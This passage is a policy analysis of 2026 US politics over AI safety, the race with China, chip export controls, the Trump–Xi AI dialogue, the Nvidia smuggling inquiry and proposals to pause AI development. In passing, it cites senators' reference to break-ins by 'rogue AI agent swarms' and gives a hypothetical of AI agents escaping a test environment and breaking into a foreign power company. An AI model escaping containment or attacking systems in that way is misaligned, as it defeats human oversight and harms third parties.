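The same poll asked people who opposed some or all of the sales which argument they found most convincing. Among those who wanted a total ban, 44 percent chose the danger of AI in the hands of an authoritarian regime, and only 17 percent chose the need for the biggest possible lead in the race. So the race argument, which members of Congress repeat most, may not be the one that persuades voters. The more popular argument is closer to the safety advocates' view that AI is dangerous, though it attributes the danger to China.

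The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills* (2026) reports on a June 18 survey of 1,023 likely voters. About two-thirds prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's adversaries, while 21 percent preferred faster innovation. The institute, which campaigns for AI safety, presents this as a choice of security over commerce. But safety advocates who want many rules for American laboratories and hawks who want none could both give that answer.

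### When the question is about slowing down

Poll questions about AI safety rules usually leave China out. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The second option would probably have drawn more support if it had included a warning that China might take the lead.

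Republican voters accept some delay too. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026), which surveyed 750 of them in May, 81 percent said the government should be able to delay a new AI system if national security experts found that it posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The question assumed that experts had already found the danger, which is the part politicians argue about. In the same poll, 77 percent supported a Trump agreement with China on AI after reading that he could force Beijing to accept American rules. That wording describes the negotiation very favorably, so the result is weak evidence of support for a deal in which both countries make concessions.

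These polls show that voters like both safety and being ahead, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. A better poll would test whether they would accept a safety rule that shortened the US lead by one month, then three, then six.

It is also unclear whether voters put the race first. Roll Call cites a RAND survey from spring 2025 in which 37 percent called American leadership in AI "critical." In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2026, 80 percent were concerned about AI, and 70 percent expected it to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 20 percent said Republicans would handle AI well, 19 percent said Democrats, and 33 percent said neither.

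### China in the 2026 campaign

Two networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the midterms, and both could use the China argument. Leading the Future, backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority," according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). It wants national AI rules, and its Texas affiliate backed candidates who favored lighter regulation. By June, Leading the Future had raised more than $75 million and spent $23.5 million.

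On the other side, Public First Action supports AI safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. An allied Republican group, Defending Our Values, ran ads in Nebraska for Pete Ricketts, a leading supporter of keeping AI chips from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Public First Action later began a $15 million campaign for Republicans that included Cotton and Hawley, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. This meant a safety group was helping to reelect Cotton, one of the Senate's best-known China hawks. Both networks also supported Byron Donalds, the Republican congressman running for governor of Florida.

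China probably mattered more in these groups' choice of candidates than in their advertisements. NBC News' *Ads funded by AI industry are flooding the 2026 election* found that the early ads were about "everything except AI." Dan Cassino, who runs the Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, told Roll Call before the election that AI would matter mainly through energy prices, which voters partly blamed on data centers. He thought the race with China might make data centers more acceptable to Republicans, but noted that voters weren't accepting higher energy prices for the sake of national security in the war with Iran.

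There is little evidence that the spending worked. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had no result yet. All but one of Public First Action's candidates had also won. Groups that mostly back favorites will get such results whatever they advertise. The clearest contest between the networks was a Democratic primary in New York City, where Public First Action supported Alex Bores, a sponsor of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Leading the Future opposed him. Bores lost, but one primary isn't enough to separate the effect of the money from everything else, let alone the effect of a message about China.

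Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of the Iran war, according to RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026). Democrats will therefore set the agenda from January 2027. Both parties see China as a rival and support using chip controls against it, so Democratic leaders can expect Republican votes for those controls. They can't count on the same votes for rules on American AI developers, because the parties could agree to keep chips from China without deciding how to govern AI at home.

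## September–December 2026: pause calls, talks with Xi and the defense bill

On September 12, 2026, two months before the midterms, the heads of the leading AI companies said they supported a coordinated slowdown in AI development, which most hawks had resisted for three years. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favor of a slowdown. Days before the executives' announcement, Jacob Coxon had quit his research job at Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could end the world if it grew out of control, according to Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar's *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (2026).

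President Trump rejected the warnings the next day. He said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins." His adviser David Sacks claimed that Coxon had coordinated with nonprofit groups that want government controls, but Coxon said he had acted on his own. In a September 14 post cited in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), Trump called the danger to humanity a hoax and wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI." Less than two weeks later, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI's risks.

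### How Republican leaders answered

House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters on September 15 that AI companies could police themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

The two halves of this answer conflict, because a slowdown shortens the US lead by the same number of months whether companies choose it or Congress orders it. Johnson either was willing to lose some of the lead or did not expect the companies to slow down. The second is more likely, since a company that slows down alone loses customers to its American rivals. Executives therefore have good reason to want a coordinated slowdown, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law.

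John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was more open to regulation. He said Congress could guard against the most serious threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead," according to a Deseret News article, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in* (2026). Katie Britt of Alabama also wanted to win the race without neglecting safety, as Yaffee reports in *America must win the AI race, but safety can't be an afterthought* (2026). Her position was close to that of Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Intelligence Committee. Thune was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, who had fought for the ban on state AI laws a year earlier. They had not released its text.

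Tom Cotton appeared beside Thune at the party's news conference that day, but his own AI bill then before the Senate was about tracking chips. Several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch.

Other members already had bills on AI safety. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their plan for federal testing, writing that recent break-ins by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed that large developers publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. Their bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which lost it support among safety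 advocates and some Democrats. Johnson signaled that the House would pass nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

### The Trump–Xi summit

Senate Democrats used Xi's visit to Washington in the last full week of September to press for votes on the chip bills. Chuck Schumer said Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race," and Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set export policy by law instead of leaving it to negotiations with Beijing, according to Roll Call.

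Some Democrats also wanted a deal on safety. Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of the most advanced models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. A senator can consistently support safety talks while refusing to bargain over chips, but a deal on those terms would be hard to negotiate. Relief from chip controls is one of the few things Washington could offer in return, so without it Beijing would have to want a safety agreement for its own sake.

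The White House published the results late on September 25. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the two governments agreed to two things:

- A Super Intelligence Dialogue: officials would discuss the technology's "risks and benefits," with the next meeting by November.
- An incident channel: each government could contact the other about serious AI incidents. Some people compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

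The dialogue's name is misleading because Trump prefers to call all AI "super intelligence," a term the White House said China had agreed to use. The officials could therefore spend their meetings on chatbots or factory robots without discussing AI far more capable than people.

The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries never agree on anything else. If an American company's AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by the US government. US officials could quickly call to explain what had happened. But the White House did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Both governments would also have to admit embarrassing failures to a rival, possibly before they understood them.

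The result fell well short of the formal agreement Cantwell's group had requested. It is closer to the advice of Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing while competing hard on everything else. Beall also wanted any treaty to depend on verification. Keeping to the November date would matter less than discussing how either country could check what the other's laboratories were doing.

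Hawks can accept the dialogue without giving up much, because talking commits neither country to slow down. The dialogue also did not stop Washington from tightening its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a new control into force eight weeks after the summit.

### The rule on remote access

Earlier controls did little about remote access because they depended mainly on a chip's destination and buyer. If a Malaysian company bought chips for its own data center and rented them to a Chinese developer over the internet, the chips never went to China and no Chinese company owned them.

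In June 2026 John Moolenaar and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer introduced a bill to help cloud companies flag suspicious customers and report misuse. "China will buy what it can and steal the rest," Moolenaar said in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026).

BIS went further with a rule that took effect on November 19. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires a license for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Whether a license is required now depends on who uses the chips as well as who owns them. BIS issued the requirement as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force while still considering changes.

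The rule's main weakness is that it depends on data centers knowing who their customers are. A Chinese developer could rent through a company in a third country, or split its work among several data centers so that none supplies a significant amount. Chinese developers allegedly reached Anthropic's models through resellers in much the same way. The Moolenaar–Gottheimer bill would help, because a provider can notice a customer training a large model even if the name on the account is false.

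The rule also has a drawback for people who want China to depend on American technology. Renting computing power to China gives the United States more leverage than selling it chips, because a data center operator can end a rental at once, while a chip already sold keeps working after US policy changes. A hawk who favors denial would answer that China gets the computing power in the meantime, and that leverage is worthless if Washington never uses it.

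### The Nvidia inquiry

Meanwhile, Congress was investigating how restricted chips reached China through intermediaries. The inquiry centered on Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company with its own data centers. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that autumn and then returned, answered House members' questions in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later he was the only witness at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee.

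Huang conceded with regret that he believed smugglers were moving computers that contained Nvidia's chips, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He told Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, during which the company had seemed unwilling to let the inspectors see "some of the boxes." He also admitted that until recently he had not clearly seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

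Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly helped smugglers. He said he believed the company had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them to China. Warren accused him of having lied earlier when he said Nvidia had no evidence of diversion. Huang replied that he had not lied and that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Members also asked about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence, and he denied giving her any confidential information, according to Mollman.

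Huang's main denial concerns what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if many of the chips went to China. Under American export rules, though, a company can be liable if it was aware that a violation was highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if the company deliberately avoided finding out. The important evidence will therefore be what Nvidia's inspectors reported about those boxes and how many chips Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed after the first warning. Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records. The hearing did not establish that Megaspeed had smuggled anything.

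Huang may also have weakened his industry's case against the Chip Security Act's location checks. As part of his defense, he told senators that Nvidia had developed and deployed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips and prevent smuggling.

### The defense bill

Scott's support could matter a great deal because his committee handles export-control law. "That door must be locked," he said of advanced chips going to China. "The key must be thrown away." He called the issue a rare point of agreement between the parties. But in his opening statement, which Hendrix reproduces, he endorsed none of the three chip bills that senators had agreed in July to put into the 2027 defense act: the AI OVERWATCH Act on sales, the Chip Security Act on smuggling and the MATCH Act on chipmaking machines.

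As of December 3, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for the defense bill, and supporters were seeking Trump's approval, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). The White House had opposed OVERWATCH earlier in the year. When Democrats demanded the bills in September, White House spokesman Kush Desai replied that Trump had already imposed "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history."

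Trump's approval is not strictly necessary. Congress overrode his veto of the defense act for 2021, and the chip bills have had lopsided votes in committee. But Republican leaders would rather not fight him over a bill that pays the troops, and a year earlier negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The Huang hearing made it more embarrassing to drop a chip measure again, though the White House still had influence over the final text.

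If the chip bills fail this month, they expire with the current Congress in early January and their sponsors must start again. That would be less of a setback than it was in 2025, because Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress and Warren is in line to succeed Scott as chair of the Banking Committee.

### A pause with a chip ban

Hawks could easily answer most earlier calls for a pause by saying that China would keep going. In 2026 some politicians began to combine a pause at home with measures to slow China down.

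Bernie Sanders started with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the Senate in March, which would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to any country without laws against AI's dangers, including threats to human survival. Unlike the hawks' export controls, this restriction depends on how a country regulates AI, so a friendly country with lax laws could lose access too.

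In September, Sanders and Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause work on the most advanced existing kinds of AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy them. Violators of the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

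The bill deals with China only briefly. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would commit the United States to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence abroad. The American pause would take effect even without an agreement.

On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Only a president can formally declare one, Gioino notes in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026), but Sanders plans to try again in January, when his side will have the majority. He acknowledged that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he "would rather be safe than sorry," according to Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026).

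Five days later Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former CIA analyst, called for an immediate pause on the most advanced models, a halt to new data centers and an end to sales of powerful chips to China. Popli reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (2026) that she presented limits on AI as a matter of national security. Her call for a pause was new, but she had already spent a year opposing H200 sales to China. In a joint statement with seven other Democrats, she had called Trump's decision to authorize those sales "a colossal economic and national security failure" (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin, Colleagues, Voice Opposition to President Trump’s Authorization to Sell NVIDIA H200*).

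Slotkin also wants a committee of members from both parties and both chambers, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. It would have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry," Slotkin (2026) wrote. That would make it much stronger than the House China committee, which can investigate but can't act on bills.

### Does the combination answer the China argument?

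The argument that a pause lets China win depends partly on China not slowing down in return. Slotkin's combination tries to slow China by force, without Beijing's agreement, which answers the argument if the force is great enough.

To see how much would be needed, take a six-month American lead and a twelve-month American pause. Let r be the speed of Chinese progress during the pause, as a share of its speed before. Then

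lead afterward = 6 − 12 × r

The United States stays ahead only if China's speed falls by more than half. The table gives estimates of r under generous assumptions about each measure's potential effect.

| What slows China | r | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | China 6 months ahead |
| No legal chip sales | 0.83 | China 4 months ahead |
| No chips rented abroad | 0.5 | Level |
| No chips rented abroad and no copying of American models | 0.25 | US 3 months ahead |

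The second row assumes that progress falls in proportion to the supply of new chips, which overstates the effect because developers would keep using the chips they already had. Nvidia's legal sales of the H200 made up roughly 17 percent of China's new supply in 2026, excluding smuggled and rented chips. Nvidia had stopped these shipments by November, so banning them in December would change little unless sales were about to resume.

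The third row uses a forecast from the Chinese company Moonshot, which reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Applying one company's forecast to every Chinese laboratory is a guess. The last row also assumes that half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, which nobody has shown, and that Chinese laboratories have no backlog of American work to copy.

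On these numbers, a ban on chip sales alone would leave the US mostly hoping that China does not catch up. The rule on rented chips, action against smuggling and better protection of American models would do more to let the US pause without losing its lead. Few hawks would object to those measures, which they already want, but they would object to using the gains to pause.

The effect of a pause also depends on its length. A three-month pause would leave the United States ahead even if nothing slowed China. Sanders's pause would last until a new department had written its rules, which could take years. Even an existing department, Commerce, took two years to make its first final award under the CHIPS Act. After a two-year pause, China would be six months ahead even if the loss of rented chips had halved its speed.

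Amodei has proposed a more cautious approach. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) quotes him as open to a verifiable pause if it is "truly global" and includes China, which he considers unlikely. Without one, he would regulate the pace of AI in democracies while controlling chip exports, stopping distillation and securing laboratories, to "slow down China enough that we can afford the pacing." This is the old safety argument for a long lead, with a promise to use some of that lead to slow down. It answers the China argument better than an open-ended pause does, because the government could adjust the pace as the lead changed.

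If the United States halted new data centers, laboratories could keep training models in the buildings they have, so research would not stop at once. But the country would give up some of its advantage in computing power, which is the advantage hawks most want to protect.

### Has any Republican hawk moved?

Hawley has come closest. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that after the midterms he urged Senate Republicans to act on AI before they lost their majority, and that his plans included a national moratorium on data centers. Sanders wants the same moratorium. But Hawley has mainly attacked data centers for raising families' electricity bills, and he was responding to Republican losses at the polls. Voters had just approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centers. His 2025 work on testing, which predates the alarm, is better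 evidence of concern about loss of control.

Roger Marshall of Kansas said in July that he would support local moratoriums because "people in Kansas are on fire." Jon Husted of Ohio proposed only that technology companies pay for the power they use. A senator could hold either position without reconsidering the race with China. Electricity costs would be as good a reason to move a data center as to cancel it.

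Support for guardrails has spread somewhat further. In December Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched a House caucus on AI safety. Whitesides rejected the idea that the only options are doing nothing and banning AI. Democrats will need Republicans like Moran, Thune and Britt in January, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Those three have accepted that some safety rules are compatible with staying ahead of China, but a pause would go much further than such rules.
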